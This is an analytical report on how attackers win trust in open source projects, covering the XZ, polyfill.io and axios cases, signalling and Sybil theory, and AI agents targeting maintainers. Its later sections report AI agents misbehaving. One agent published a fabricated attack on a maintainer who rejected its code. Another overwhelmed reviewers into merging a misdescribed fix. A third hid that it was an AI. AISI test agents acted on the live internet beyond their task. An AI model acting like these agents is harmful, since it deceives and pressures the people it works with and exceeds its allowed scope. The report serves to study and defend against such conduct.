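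This was grooming, a series of individually harmless contacts that make a target more willing to trust one party. Hackread's *UNC1069 Targets Node.js Maintainers via Fake LinkedIn, Slack Profiles* describes the group as spending weeks building rapport before sending a harmful link. But Saayman trusted a business contact, not a contributor. The attackers wrote no code for axios that anybody valued, and he never decided to give them access to the project.

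The distinction affects which defences work. The attackers published with a stolen long-lived access token even though npm had tightened its security considerably after earlier attacks (VentureBeat, 2026). Shorter-lived tokens and a separate computer for publishing would make such a theft harder, but they would not have stopped Tan, who had permission to publish and used his own account.

An attacker can also buy control of a project instead of earning its maintainers' trust. Polyfill.io supplied JavaScript code that let older browsers support newer features. Websites fetched the code from that address whenever a visitor opened a page, so whoever controlled the address could change what ran on all of those sites. In February 2024 a company called Funnull bought the service, and by June it was redirecting visitors to harmful sites, according to cside's *The Polyfill[.]io web supply chain attack*.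 The US Treasury, which imposed sanctions on Funnull in May 2025, describes these as scam and online gambling sites, some of them linked to Chinese criminal money laundering.

Funnull bought an address that other people had made trustworthy over about a decade, rather than earning trust through useful work of its own. The sale changed who controlled the address without changing anything that the website owners who trusted it could easily see. Willison (2024) records that Andrew Betts, who created the service, had never owned the address and had no say in the sale. Betts had been telling websites to remove the code since February, but many never did. cside reports that a search in May 2026 still found 61,593 web pages containing the address, although its registrar had by then acted against it.

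### Harm intended from the start

In January 2022 Marak Squires, who wrote the popular JavaScript packages colors and faker, released a version of colors that made programs print garbled text in an endless loop, and deleted the code from faker. He had complained earlier about large companies using his work for free. That March, the developer behind node-ipc, a package that lets programs exchange messages, released versions that overwrote files on computers that seemed to be in Russia or Belarus, to protest the invasion of Ukraine.

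Both men had years of real work behind them, and there is no sign that they did it to prepare for sabotage. They also owned the packages, so nobody had to grant them rights. This makes no difference to a user who installs the update, but it matters for prevention, because even a perfect method for judging newcomers' motives would have missed both men. Only a limit on what one maintainer can release alone would help against both patient attackers and authors who change their minds.

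Intention is also the condition that outsiders find hardest to judge. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) reports a discussion among twelve participants from six US government agencies, who considered example code from a public catalogue of common weaknesses the best material for a malicious commit, because the committer could pass it off as a well-known mistake. Honest mistakes of this kind are common. Wu and Lu collected 138 officially recorded Linux vulnerabilities that small, apparently well-meant patches had introduced. One of these patches added a single line that looked like good practice, and the resulting vulnerability stayed in the kernel for five years.

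Maintainers can also see malice where there is none. In April 2021, members of the same Minnesota group sent the kernel some patches from a different project, under their own names. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, thought the patches were another experiment, banned the university from contributing and began removing its earlier work. The researchers apologised for the 2020 study in *An open letter to the Linux community* (University of Minnesota, 2021), but said that the 190 patches under review were unrelated to it and, as far as they could tell, correct. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew their paper two days later.

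The advisory board thanked 85 kernel developers for helping to check the university's old patches, according to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). Many of the patches were sound and stayed in the kernel. Reviewers had refused to believe real contributors in 2021, eight months after taking invented ones at their word. Machek, a kernel developer, noted that there had been no deception in 2021 and asked whether the kernel community owed the university an apology too.

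### Pressure from invented people

The strangers who pressed Collin to share control of XZ were probably sockpuppets. Such pressure isn't part of the definition because a slow trust-building attack can happen without it. Tarr, for example, gave up event-stream without any known pressure campaign against him. Pressure can also occur without slow trust-building, and some takeover attempts consist almost entirely of it.

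In April 2024, about two weeks after the XZ discovery, two foundations that support open source projects warned of such an attempt. Ginn and Arasaratnam, in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, describe a series of emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects. The emails had different names but similar wording, and the GitHub addresses behind them overlapped. They urged the foundation to update one of its popular projects to "address any critical vulnerabilities", without identifying any. The sender or senders wanted to become maintainers despite having done little for the project. The foundation gave them no access. It also saw a similar pattern in two JavaScript projects that it didn't host, and reported its concerns to the US government's cybersecurity agency.

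The alert doesn't name the projects or print the emails, so outsiders can't judge how serious the attempt was. From the description, it looks crude. Whoever wrote the emails skipped the months of useful patches that had made Tan a believable candidate, which probably explains why the foundation turned them down so easily.

A 2020 incident at F-Droid, an app store for open source Android software, may not have been an attack. A new contributor offered a change to the store's search function that users had long wanted and the maintainers hadn't found time to make. 404 Media's *Bullying in Open Source Software Is a Massive Security Vulnerability* describes the months of argument that followed. The contributor kept asking when the change would be merged, and others joined in support. One argued that it only needed to be better than the existing search, and that newcomers would stop contributing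 if their work never got merged. Hans-Christoph Steiner, one of F-Droid's developers, replied that search had been poor since the beginning and that "we have time to get this right". The contributor eventually gave up in anger. When Steiner reviewed the code, he found that it allowed SQL injection, in which text entered as a search can act as a command to the app's database.

Steiner wondered at the time whether this was an attack or whether he was "just paranoid". After the XZ discovery he leaned towards an attack, because the contributor had deleted the account in response to the review and so many new accounts had taken an interest (SecurityWeek, *XZ Utils Backdoor Attack Brings Another Similar Incident to Light*). He accepts that the flaw could have been an honest mistake, but says that is why it would make a good cover story.

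The evidence for sockpuppets at F-Droid is weak, however. According to a former F-Droid contributor, one of the people pressing for the merge was a long-standing contributor to the project and another had a record of work elsewhere. New developers often introduce this kind of flaw by mistake, and it would have been of limited use to an attacker, who would have needed the victim or another app to start the search. Real users also wanted the change, and their honest impatience could have got the flaw merged without any plot. In *Sort by title first in F-Droid client*, a thread on the project's forum, one person made the same complaint about search, and another hoped the proposed change wouldn't "get moldy because it is not the perfect solution".

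Pressure like this exploits several weaknesses at once. Ginn and Arasaratnam emphasise maintainers' sense of duty to their projects and users. They advise maintainers to notice when an exchange leaves them feeling inadequate, or as though they aren't doing enough. Many maintainers already feel this way, and the accusation hurts more when it is partly true, as it was for XZ. The complaints also tire maintainers, because each one needs an answer, and answering takes time away from the backlog that people are complaining about. According to Steiner, overloaded maintainers who "feel ganged up on" communicate less clearly, which makes it easier for an attacker to get into a trusted position.

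A few accounts can also look like a consensus. Maintainers hear from only a tiny fraction of their users, since people whose software works have no reason to write. Three strangers who complain in the same month may be the only users the maintainer has heard from, and nothing on a mailing list shows whether they are three people or one.

The final element is a capable helper who happens to be available. A maintainer who refuses to share control has to keep doing the work and defending the refusal. Agreeing ends both and seems generous. The other accounts pressure the maintainer, and they can be rude because they have no reputation to lose. This lets the helper stay polite and keep sending patches.

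O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source* treats the bullying as the new element in the XZ attack, because attackers who manipulate people usually ask for help or offer it. It argues that such pressure was possible only because many projects tolerate abuse. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made the same point when she called open source's harsh manners "a significant attack surface". Stricter rules of conduct would have removed Kumar's insults, but not Ens's sympathetic question about whether Collin should hand something over, or the F-Droid argument about welcoming newcomers, which appealed to values that most maintainers share.

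It is hard to say how much the pressure adds. Collin had mentioned a larger role for Tan before the worst of it, and both F-Droid and the OpenJS Foundation held out. It can also backfire by making a maintainer suspicious. The OpenJS alert lists these warning signs:

- People whom the community hardly knows pursue a maintainer, or the organisation behind a project, in a friendly but aggressive and persistent way.
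- New or unknown people ask to become maintainers.
- Other unknown people, who may be sockpuppets, endorse them.
- Pull requests include binary files that nobody can read.
- Source code is deliberately obscure or hard to understand.
- Security problems become gradually more serious.
- The project departs from its usual way of building and releasing software, which could let in harmful code from outside.
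- Somebody creates false urgency, especially if it leads a maintainer to review less thoroughly or skip a control.

The alert's example of gradually growing problems is Tan's change to libarchive, which has no proven link to the backdoor. The signs in the code also come late. At XZ, the clearest ones appeared only in February 2024, when Tan already had all the permissions the attack needed. The signs in people's behaviour come early enough to be useful, but many honest users are also persistent, unknown and in a hurry. A maintainer who sees several of these signs together has good reason to slow down and ask a colleague, but not to accuse anyone.

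### How common the attack is

XZ Utils is the only public case that appears to meet all three conditions. O'Reilly asks whether such an attack had happened before and answers, "No one knows (yet)."

The XZ and event-stream attacks were both discovered because of errors in the attackers' code. The XZ backdoor slowed down logins, and the event-stream code used an outdated function that set off a warning in another program after almost two months. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) write in *Not In My Git Yard* that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to put backdoors into widely used projects. These attacks are designed to stay hidden, so the known attempts are a biased sample that leaves out attackers who made no visible error.

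Failed attacks are nearly as hard to count. The F-Droid discussion, which Risky Biz News' *F-Droid narrowly avoided XZ-like incident in 2020* (2024) dates to June 2020, was public from the start but became news only when Steiner recalled it almost four years later. A slow campaign that fails earlier may leave nothing to report. If an attacker spends a year sending good patches, never gets commit access and gives up, the maintainers see only a helpful contributor who drifted away, as volunteers often do.

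One known case is weak evidence of how many campaigns there have been, because any estimate depends almost entirely on the share that gets discovered, which nobody knows. If each campaign independently has a one in ten chance of becoming public, the probability that exactly one comes to light is 18% with two campaigns, about 39% with ten, and 14% with thirty, so one known case would be unsurprising with any of these totals. If half of all campaigns became public, the probability would be about 1% with ten campaigns, and the true total would probably be very small.

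The length of these campaigns makes recent trends even harder to see. Tan's first malicious commit came on day 815. An imitator who began in April 2024 and kept the same pace would have reached that point in late June 2026, and one who began at the start of 2025 would do only honest work until the spring of 2027. A lack of new cases by the end of 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has started a campaign since capable AI agents became widely available.

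The prominent attacks of 2025 and 2026 mostly relied on theft. VentureBeat quotes a description of stolen credentials as "the recurring theme across npm". Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attackers in 2026 using compromised credentials to spread harmful code through several channels that the company Checkmarx uses to distribute its tools. The axios attackers also approached other maintainers. SecurityWeek reports that their targets included the chief executive and several engineers of the security company Socket, and those who have spoken publicly say the attempts failed. Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* reports a further OpenSSF warning about unknown attackers using similar methods on other developers. These attackers use invented identities and some patience, but they aim to get into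 a maintainer's computer or account, not to become a colleague.

Theft is probably much more common than slow trust-building, since the axios attackers needed about two weeks and Tan needed more than two years. The known cases probably exaggerate the difference in frequency, though, because users noticed the axios attack within an hour, whereas a good backdoor from a trusted maintainer might go unnoticed for years.

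No second complete case has come to light in the more than two and a half years that maintainers have known what to look for. This is some evidence that such attacks weren't widespread before 2024, but it is weak because the first case was discovered only by accident.

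## What a contributor's reputation tells a maintainer

A maintainer deciding whether to share control of a project can seldom check a contributor's motives directly, so they rely on the contributor's reputation, meaning what they infer from the visible record of past behaviour. That record is good evidence of skill but much weaker evidence of intention, because a patient attacker has good reason to do the same work as an honest volunteer.

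Reviewers still rely heavily on reputation. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, a companion to their paper on review costs, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report that 77.9% of the 239 practitioners said an author's track record helped shape their initial trust in a human-written pull request. When checking complicated logic in such a pull request, 52.6% sometimes simply trusted the author's reasoning. A contributor with a good reputation can therefore receive lighter review well before receiving any formal rights.

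### When a costly signal works

The economist Michael Spence concluded in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that education, which any applicant may acquire, can help employers distinguish able workers from less able ones only if it costs the able ones less. In his example, a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an able worker 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less able worker *y* and the able worker *y*/2, in money, time and effort. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has at least a required amount, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else.

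Getting the education raises anyone's pay by 1. The less able worker won't get it if *y\** is more than 1, and the able worker will if *y\** is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though the education in this example makes nobody more productive. If a new technology cut the less able worker's cost to *y*/2 as well, no requirement would separate the groups, because both would meet any requirement below 2 and neither would meet a higher one.

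Merged patches fit Spence's condition quite well as a signal of skill, since poor programmers find good patches harder to write. They fit it badly as a signal of honesty, because an attacker who programs as well as an honest contributor needs the same number of hours for the same patch. The honest contributor gets more from the patch itself, perhaps a fix they needed or some enjoyment, but the attacker may expect a far larger prize at the end. A requirement can keep attackers out only if meeting it is more trouble than the prize is worth to them, and it is useful only if honest people will still meet it.

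AI has already weakened a signal of this kind in another market. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, where programmers apply for small jobs with a short written proposal and a price. Before language models were common, closely tailored proposals took effort and predicted which workers would finish the job successfully. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Once language models were common, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted success. In a simulation of the earlier market without any written signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also finds that cover letters became less informative on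 a similar platform, and predicts worse effects in markets with fewer other credible signals.

Merged patches should keep more of their value as evidence about a contributor than proposals, which are only promises, because a maintainer has accepted each patch and has usually read it. But merged patches are losing some of that value too. According to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026), the need for project knowledge and sustained effort once helped limit the number of plausible contributions. *You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of projects' AI policies, observes that AI now reduces the effort needed to produce patches, explanations and tests.

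### What cheaper patches do to deterrence

Suppose an attacker would gain *V* by abusing release rights and expects to succeed with probability *p*, so that the attempt is worth *pV*. Each accepted patch costs the attacker *c*, including the cost of any rejected attempts along the way. If the maintainer requires *n* accepted patches before granting the rights, meeting the requirement costs *nc*. The attack stops being worthwhile when *nc* is greater than *pV*, or in other words when

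*n* > *pV* / *c*.

If *V* is $200,000 and *p* is 10%, then *pV* is $20,000. If an accepted patch costs $200 in programmer time, requiring more than 100 patches deters the attacker. If AI cuts that cost to $5, the requirement has to exceed 4,000 patches, or 40 times as many. These figures are illustrative, but the factor of 40 depends only on the two costs per patch.

Hardly any project could use the higher number, because at fifteen minutes of review per patch, 4,000 patches take a maintainer 1,000 hours, while 100 take 25. Honest newcomers can use AI too, but it won't give them thousands of bugs they care about fixing. Most would give up long before the end, and many never meant to stay. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which casual contributors were almost half of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but made under 2% of the commits. They also cite a study by Afroz and colleagues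 in which maintainers merged one-time contributors' pull requests at a rate 18% below the rate estimated without AI contributions. Maintainers may already be turning away more newcomers' patches because other people can now produce patches with little effort.

The calculation leaves out the other costs of a whole campaign, such as keeping up an identity for years. It also assumes that the attacker cares about money. If a government valued the attempt at $5 million, deterring it would take more than 25,000 patches even at $200 each, so counting patches could not have kept out the richest attackers.

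### Free identities

A contributor banned from a project can return the next day under another name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem as a game in which randomly matched pairs of players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and some players leave after each round while others join. If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. But a cheat who can freely change names can escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. To discourage this, established players have to treat every newcomer worse than they treat each other, which Friedman and Resnick call paying one's dues.

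They prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes or act out of malice, no stable arrangement does much better. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the dues leave the group with about 5% less than full cooperation would give it. Some distrust of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable when people can choose new names freely.

But dues deter a patient attacker less than they deter the cheats in this model. In the model, cheating brings the same small gain in every round, so an established player would rather keep a good name than start over under a new one and face the dues again. In open source, the gain from cheating can jump from almost nothing on a spelling correction to a fortune on a release. An attacker who plans to cheat only once, on a release, doesn't mind losing the name afterwards.

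Friedman and Resnick also consider charging an entry fee. They find that the best fee will often exclude some honest players and still fail to deter the wealthiest from cheating. A requirement of 4,000 patches would have the same fault. They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An intermediary checks who the person is, but cryptography prevents it from learning which pseudonym that person uses. This would stop a banned contributor from rejoining under a new pseudonym, but it would not prevent a first offence.

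One person can also use several names at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines this problem in computer networks, where the same job is often given to several members to protect against a dishonest one. The protection fails if one party secretly runs them all. Douceur showed that, without a trusted authority to check identities, such an attack is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

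A network might, for example, set each newcomer a task that uses up most of an ordinary computer's capacity. An attacker with ten times that capacity can pass as ten members. If the network tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can reuse one computer to pass as any number of members. Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. If the network accepts anyone whom three members recommend, an attacker who gets three false members in can use them to recommend any number of others.

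Open source projects judge newcomers at different times, over months, so one person can do the work of several invented contributors in turn. If whoever ran Jia Tan also ran Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, the pressure on Lasse Collin was a small Sybil attack, in which one person poses as several. Douceur's "The Sybil Attack" opens with Judith Donath's remark that some people claim one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". AI agents loosen the limit that time and energy placed on anyone whose invented contributors had to write working code and answer questions about it.

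### Records that cost little

Some accounts build a record without contributing anything. *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs* (Solar Designer, 2024) reproduces a June 2024 notice from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which reported that maintainers had seen accounts commenting on or approving issues and pull requests that were already closed. This activity made the accounts look like contributors to those projects.

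The same discussion describes another trick. Linux kernel developers email changes to Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, and GitHub holds only a copy of the code. In March 2024, somebody opened a GitHub pull request containing a commit identical to one that another developer had already sent him. When Torvalds accepted the original, GitHub automatically marked the pull request as merged, even though the person who opened it had neither written the change nor sent it to him. Neither trick requires AI. Nor does either prove bad intent, since a job applicant might also want a fuller profile. A maintainer who only glances at the profile may miss both tricks, but can detect them by following the links.

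The account "Kai Gritun" did real work very quickly. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* summarises an investigation of the account by the security company Socket. The account was created on 1 February 2026 and opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks. Maintainers merged several, including some in the well-known projects Nx and ESLint Plugin Unicorn, without realising that they were dealing with an AI agent. The agent also took part in technical discussions and refined its code in response.

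The AI agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid consulting, citing its merged pull requests as credentials. One recipient was Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the PouchDB database. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) quotes the email, in which the agent said it was an AI, mentioned "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw" (an open source agent project), and asked to contribute to high-impact projects. Its GitHub profile and commercial website didn't disclose that it was an AI.

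Nobody has shown that the account was malicious, and it is unclear how much a person directed it. Apostol likens its behaviour to the trust-building in the XZ attack, only faster. But Tan won one maintainer's trust by helping with one project for more than a year, while the agent sent barely more than one pull request to each repository, and there is no report that anyone gave it rights. It did gain a list of merges that a busy maintainer elsewhere might accept as a reference.

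Reviewers say they would treat a contributor differently if they knew it was an AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 52.7% of reviewers reported high or very high initial trust in human-written pull requests, but only 15.5% did for AI-written ones. For AI-written changes, they paid more attention to the size of the change and less to how well the responsible person knew that part of the code. When approving AI-written changes, 55.2% relied mainly on being able to reason through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written changes. The share who relied mainly on tests was 23.8% for AI-written changes, compared with 41.0% for human-written ones.

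This is a sensible response to signals becoming easier to produce, because it makes the decision depend more on the code and less on who sent it. But these are questionnaire answers about what reviewers do when they believe AI wrote the code, and an attacker would have good reason to hide that AI wrote it.

Automatic scoring wouldn't remove the difficulty. *ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving maintainers a score for each contributor, human or AI, based on seven signs of good security practice. It names "reputation spoofing" as a threat and gives XZ as the example. Its sources of evidence include a history of harmless contributions, which Tan had until early 2024. If the formula were public, a patient attacker could also use it to decide what to do next. The design leaves out stolen accounts, since a reputation is useful only if the same person keeps control of the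 account.

### Which signals are still hard to fake

The table ranks six signals from easiest to hardest to fake. Nobody has measured this, so the order is a judgement based on the arguments and cases above.

| Signal | What an impostor needs | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Review comments | An account and plausible remarks | Does nearly all the work |
| Merged patches | Changes that a maintainer accepts | Does most of the work, but somebody still has to accept them |
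| Elapsed time | An early start | Can't shorten the wait, but can keep many accounts active during it |
| Vouching | One established member who is dishonest or deceived | Helps to keep up friendly contact with several members |
| A verified identity | False documents, or a real person willing to lend a name | Helps with forgery, but much less if somebody checks in person |
| A meeting in person | Someone who turns up and can discuss the work | Very little |

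Review comments come first because nobody has to accept them. A long series of comments that turn out to be right is better evidence, but only of skill. That limit matters because the practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed judge newcomers who submit AI-written code more by how they take part in the current review than by profile-level reputation alone. This works well against padded profiles but poorly against an agent that can discuss its code, as Kai Gritun did.

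Spence distinguished signals, which people can change, from indices, such as age, which they can't. Elapsed time is an index in this sense, because a contributor can't make a year pass faster. A waiting period therefore gives other people time to notice mistakes and discourages anyone who wants quick results. But a hundred accounts can age during the same year, so waiting adds little work for an attacker who has started several campaigns at once. At least one attacker, Tan, was prepared to wait.

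A recommendation depends on the judgement of the person who gives it. When Collin proposed Tan as a joint maintainer of the Linux kernel's XZ code, he was apparently honest, knew the software better than anyone and had worked with Tan for two years. Raskin and colleagues report that some projects now require an existing member to vouch for each newcomer. This should keep out many careless strangers, but it would have helped Tan, because Collin was willing to recommend him.

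Identity checks address the Sybil problem more directly. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate such attacks, but says that in practice, ensuring each person has only one identity requires a manual or in-person process. In-person meetings are hard to fake because one person can't easily play several contributors in front of the same people, and an impostor who attends can be recognised later. A video call is much weaker evidence, since the axios attackers staged one with a group of supposed colleagues.

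These checks exclude people who can't travel or who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and Collin, an unpaid volunteer, had no obvious way to carry them out. They also don't show what someone intends. The developers who sabotaged colors and node-ipc were real people with real histories, and an intelligence agency could send a real programmer to a conference. A known identity helps mainly by limiting each person to one attempt and giving them something to lose.

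### Whether a faked record does any harm

One objection is that an attacker's good patches still help the project, even if they were written to gain trust. If attackers have to improve a project before they can damage it, and many give up or fail, the project may gain more than it loses. Friedman and Resnick's model gives this some support. In it, dues that benefit established members waste less than a slow start that benefits nobody, and useful patches are like those dues because they benefit the project. Collin did get more than two years of help from Tan, and he kept nearly all of that work.

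The balance looks worse once the possible damage is included. If the 100 patches in the earlier example are worth the $200 each that they cost to write, the project gains $20,000. A backdoor in widely used software could cost its users far more than that, and most of those users never see what the maintainer gets in return. AI also shrinks the gain. When anyone can produce a patch for $5, including the maintainer, a contributor who submits one saves the project very little, and the maintainer still has to spend fifteen minutes reviewing it.

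The objection is a good reason to merge a sound patch from anyone after reading it, but not to reward the sender with commit access or release rights, because the project has the improvement as soon as the maintainer merges the patch. A maintainer who keeps these decisions separate can benefit from an attacker's honest work at much less risk, but still has to review every change and publish every release. An exhausted volunteer like Collin looks for a second maintainer to share that work.

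## What AI agents have already done to maintainers

The AI agent Kai Gritun got pull requests merged and then offered maintainers paid consulting, but it did little visible harm. Other agents caused more trouble in three incidents in 2026. One published an attack on a maintainer who had rejected its code, one got a mistaken fix into the program that installs Fedora Linux, and one invented people to vouch for harmful code. Nobody has shown that a person ordered any of this.

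### Matplotlib, February

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, has about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, had written up a possible small speedup as a "good first issue", an easy task reserved for new contributors. In February a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request for it. The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh closed the pull request because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in any new code and to show that they understand it.

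The agent responded with a blog post of roughly 1,100 words about Shambaugh. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes how the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. In the post, the agent blamed the rejection on insecurity and fear of competition, and called it discrimination. It then linked to the post from the closed pull request (Willison, 2026). In a second post, it listed lessons from the dispute, including "Fight back". The agent later apologised but kept sending pull requests to other projects.

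None of this got the code merged. After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the speed gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code, so they would have rejected the change from anyone. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He already knew that the author was an AI agent, so he didn't fear that an obsessed stranger might hurt him, and he had time to start writing his own account the same day.

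Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where somebody had linked straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then had to withdraw an article about the dispute because it contained quotations from him that an AI had made up. His reputation was at risk for days because he had closed one pull request. Whoever ran the agent risked much less, since they could have started again under another name.

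About six days after the post appeared, somebody came forward anonymously as the agent's operator and called the project a social experiment. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about the work. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

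The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality, which Shambaugh reproduces. The file described the agent as a programming god and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had been added or changed.

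Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. To show that people do pretend to be agents, he cites an early study from Tsinghua University, which estimated that humans produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. His best evidence against a human author is that the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the post eight hours into that period.

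That pattern makes it very unlikely that a person typed everything, but it doesn't rule out a single instruction from the operator, who could message the agent throughout. No outsider has seen the logs that would settle the question. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* (2026) argued that people were too credulous about the story. The account went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

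Shambaugh describes himself as the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", which overstates what happened. The agent, MJ Rathbun, had no invented supporters and no reported earlier record at matplotlib, and there is no sign that its code was harmful. It behaved somewhat like Jigar Kumar, the stranger who insulted Lasse Collin for being slow to merge Jia Tan's patches. But Kumar's rudeness left Tan free to stay polite, while Rathbun submitted the code and insulted the maintainer from the same account. That gave matplotlib a good reason to refuse its next patch as well.

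Agents may do less dramatic but more widespread harm by taking tasks meant for newcomers. Shambaugh spent longer describing and testing the improvement than it would have taken him to make the change, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. Some newcomers who start on tasks like this eventually become maintainers. If agents take these tasks, projects will have fewer people they know well to turn to when a tired maintainer needs help.

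### Fedora, April and May

On 27 May, Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality assurance team wrote to a contributor, copying in two of the project's mailing lists, about an AI agent that seemed to be working through the contributor's account. Williamson (2026) called the results "kind of erratic". The agent had assigned dozens of bug reports to the account, although the contributor didn't maintain the affected packages and couldn't fix them in Fedora. It had closed other reports as soon as it sent a fix to the software's original developers, long before the fix could reach Fedora's users. Some of its closing comments only repeated the report. Another confidently blamed a computer's firmware and recommended installing a driver that Williamson thought could cause other problems.

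LWN's *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) traces the account's genuine history in the bug tracker back to at least 2016, though its owner had never been especially active. The first suspicious action Williamson found was on 7 April, when the account changed the priority and severity of a bug for no obvious reason. AI Beat (2026) describes about seven weeks of activity, but most of it fell in the 15 days from 12 May, when the account first took over a bug report and became regularly active.

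During that period the agent also sent pull requests to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. The agent described one as a fix for a bug that made installation fail, but the patch preserved a setting for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and seemed to have nothing to do with the bug. Eric Sandeen, another developer on the mailing list, thought the language model had made up the connection. Framing means describing a code change so that the reader judges it by the description instead of the code. It misleads a reviewer in the same way whether the author is lying or, as was probably true here, a language model has produced a confident mistake.

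A maintainer objected, and according to Williamson, the agent answered with generated justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix". Martin Kolman, a member of the Anaconda team, describes the exchanges differently. He says his team spent a lot of time reviewing pull requests from "what initially looked like a new eager contributor". After a while the replies began to look odd, but they stayed plausible, and the contributor neither argued nor ignored questions. If Kolman is right, the agent succeeded by answering everything politely, as reviewers normally hope a newcomer will.

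The reviewer had to check each answer, while the agent could easily produce another. The Context (2026) argues that sending a patch back for more work is an effective sanction only against people, who dislike rejection and want to protect their reputations. Answering a page of objections also takes a person an evening, so a contributor with a weak case often gives up, but an agent has no such reason to stop.

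Two of the pull requests went out in Anaconda 45.5 on 26 May, the day before Williamson raised the alarm. Kolman found this when he checked on 28 May. The team had already reversed the changes in its main branch, and Kolman proposed withdrawing 45.5 as a precaution and building a corrected version the next day. AI Beat lists four other projects that received patches: an image viewer, an audio tool, a program that handles requests for administrator rights on the LXQt desktop, and the command-line tool for openSUSE's build service. Some of these projects' maintainers may not have known anything was wrong until Williamson followed up on the pull requests he had found. He reported that nothing he had seen so far looked "outright *malicious*".

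A Fedora user called Yanko Kaneti noticed strange changes in the bug tracker and mentioned them in a chat channel, and Williamson then went through the history of the agent's account. Code review hadn't exposed the agent, so it would probably have gone undetected for longer if it had sent only pull requests.

There are three main explanations for what happened, and two of them can be true together:

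- **Somebody stole the account.** Its owner told Williamson that his credentials had been compromised and that he hadn't run the agent. It's FOSS (2026) reports the incident as a hijacking, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.
- **Somebody let an agent run without supervision.** This could have been the owner, despite his denial, or a thief.
- **Somebody was preparing an attack.** Kolman pointed out that the preparation for XZ had looked very similar, with a new contributor slowly gaining trust through harmless changes. He added that he was "not saying this was it".

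Williamson wasn't sure whom he was writing to. The reply named an official GitHub account that was an hour old. It didn't read much like the owner's earlier emails, and Williamson suspected that a language model had written it or helped write it. He thought the owner might be telling the truth, might have controlled the agent all along, or might still be locked out while an attacker answered his email.

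The best explanation for the mistakes is that the agent was unsupervised. Kolman's comparison with XZ describes what the reviewers saw well, but unlike Tan, this agent sent mistaken patches from the start, annoyed people in the bug tracker and worked across five projects. Anyone hoping to become a trusted maintainer would have had good reason to avoid all three. The patches to the administrator-rights program and the build tool are a little worrying because both would be useful targets, but two projects out of five are weak evidence of deliberate targeting.

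The agent got its code merged into Anaconda by being plausible and persistent for about two weeks. The reputation somebody else had built on the old account over ten years probably contributed little to the bad merge, because the pull requests came from a separate GitHub account and Kolman's team thought they were dealing with a newcomer. The old account's standing did help in the bug tracker, where it belonged to groups whose members could reassign and close other people's reports. Fedora has since removed the account from those groups.

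The incident also revived an argument about whether Fedora should require two-factor authentication. Daniel Berrangé, a developer at Red Hat, said contributors had last debated this after the XZ attack, and the only result he remembered was a recommendation for packagers with especially wide access. Another contributor, Fabio Valentini, replied that the agent had acted through the bug tracker and GitHub, which use separate logins. Two-factor authentication would also make no difference if the owner had run the agent himself.

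### The AI Security Institute's test, July

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests what new AI models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. In July it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts. In ten of them, agents went beyond the test and acted on the live internet, sometimes against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 such actions, all between 25 and 28 July.

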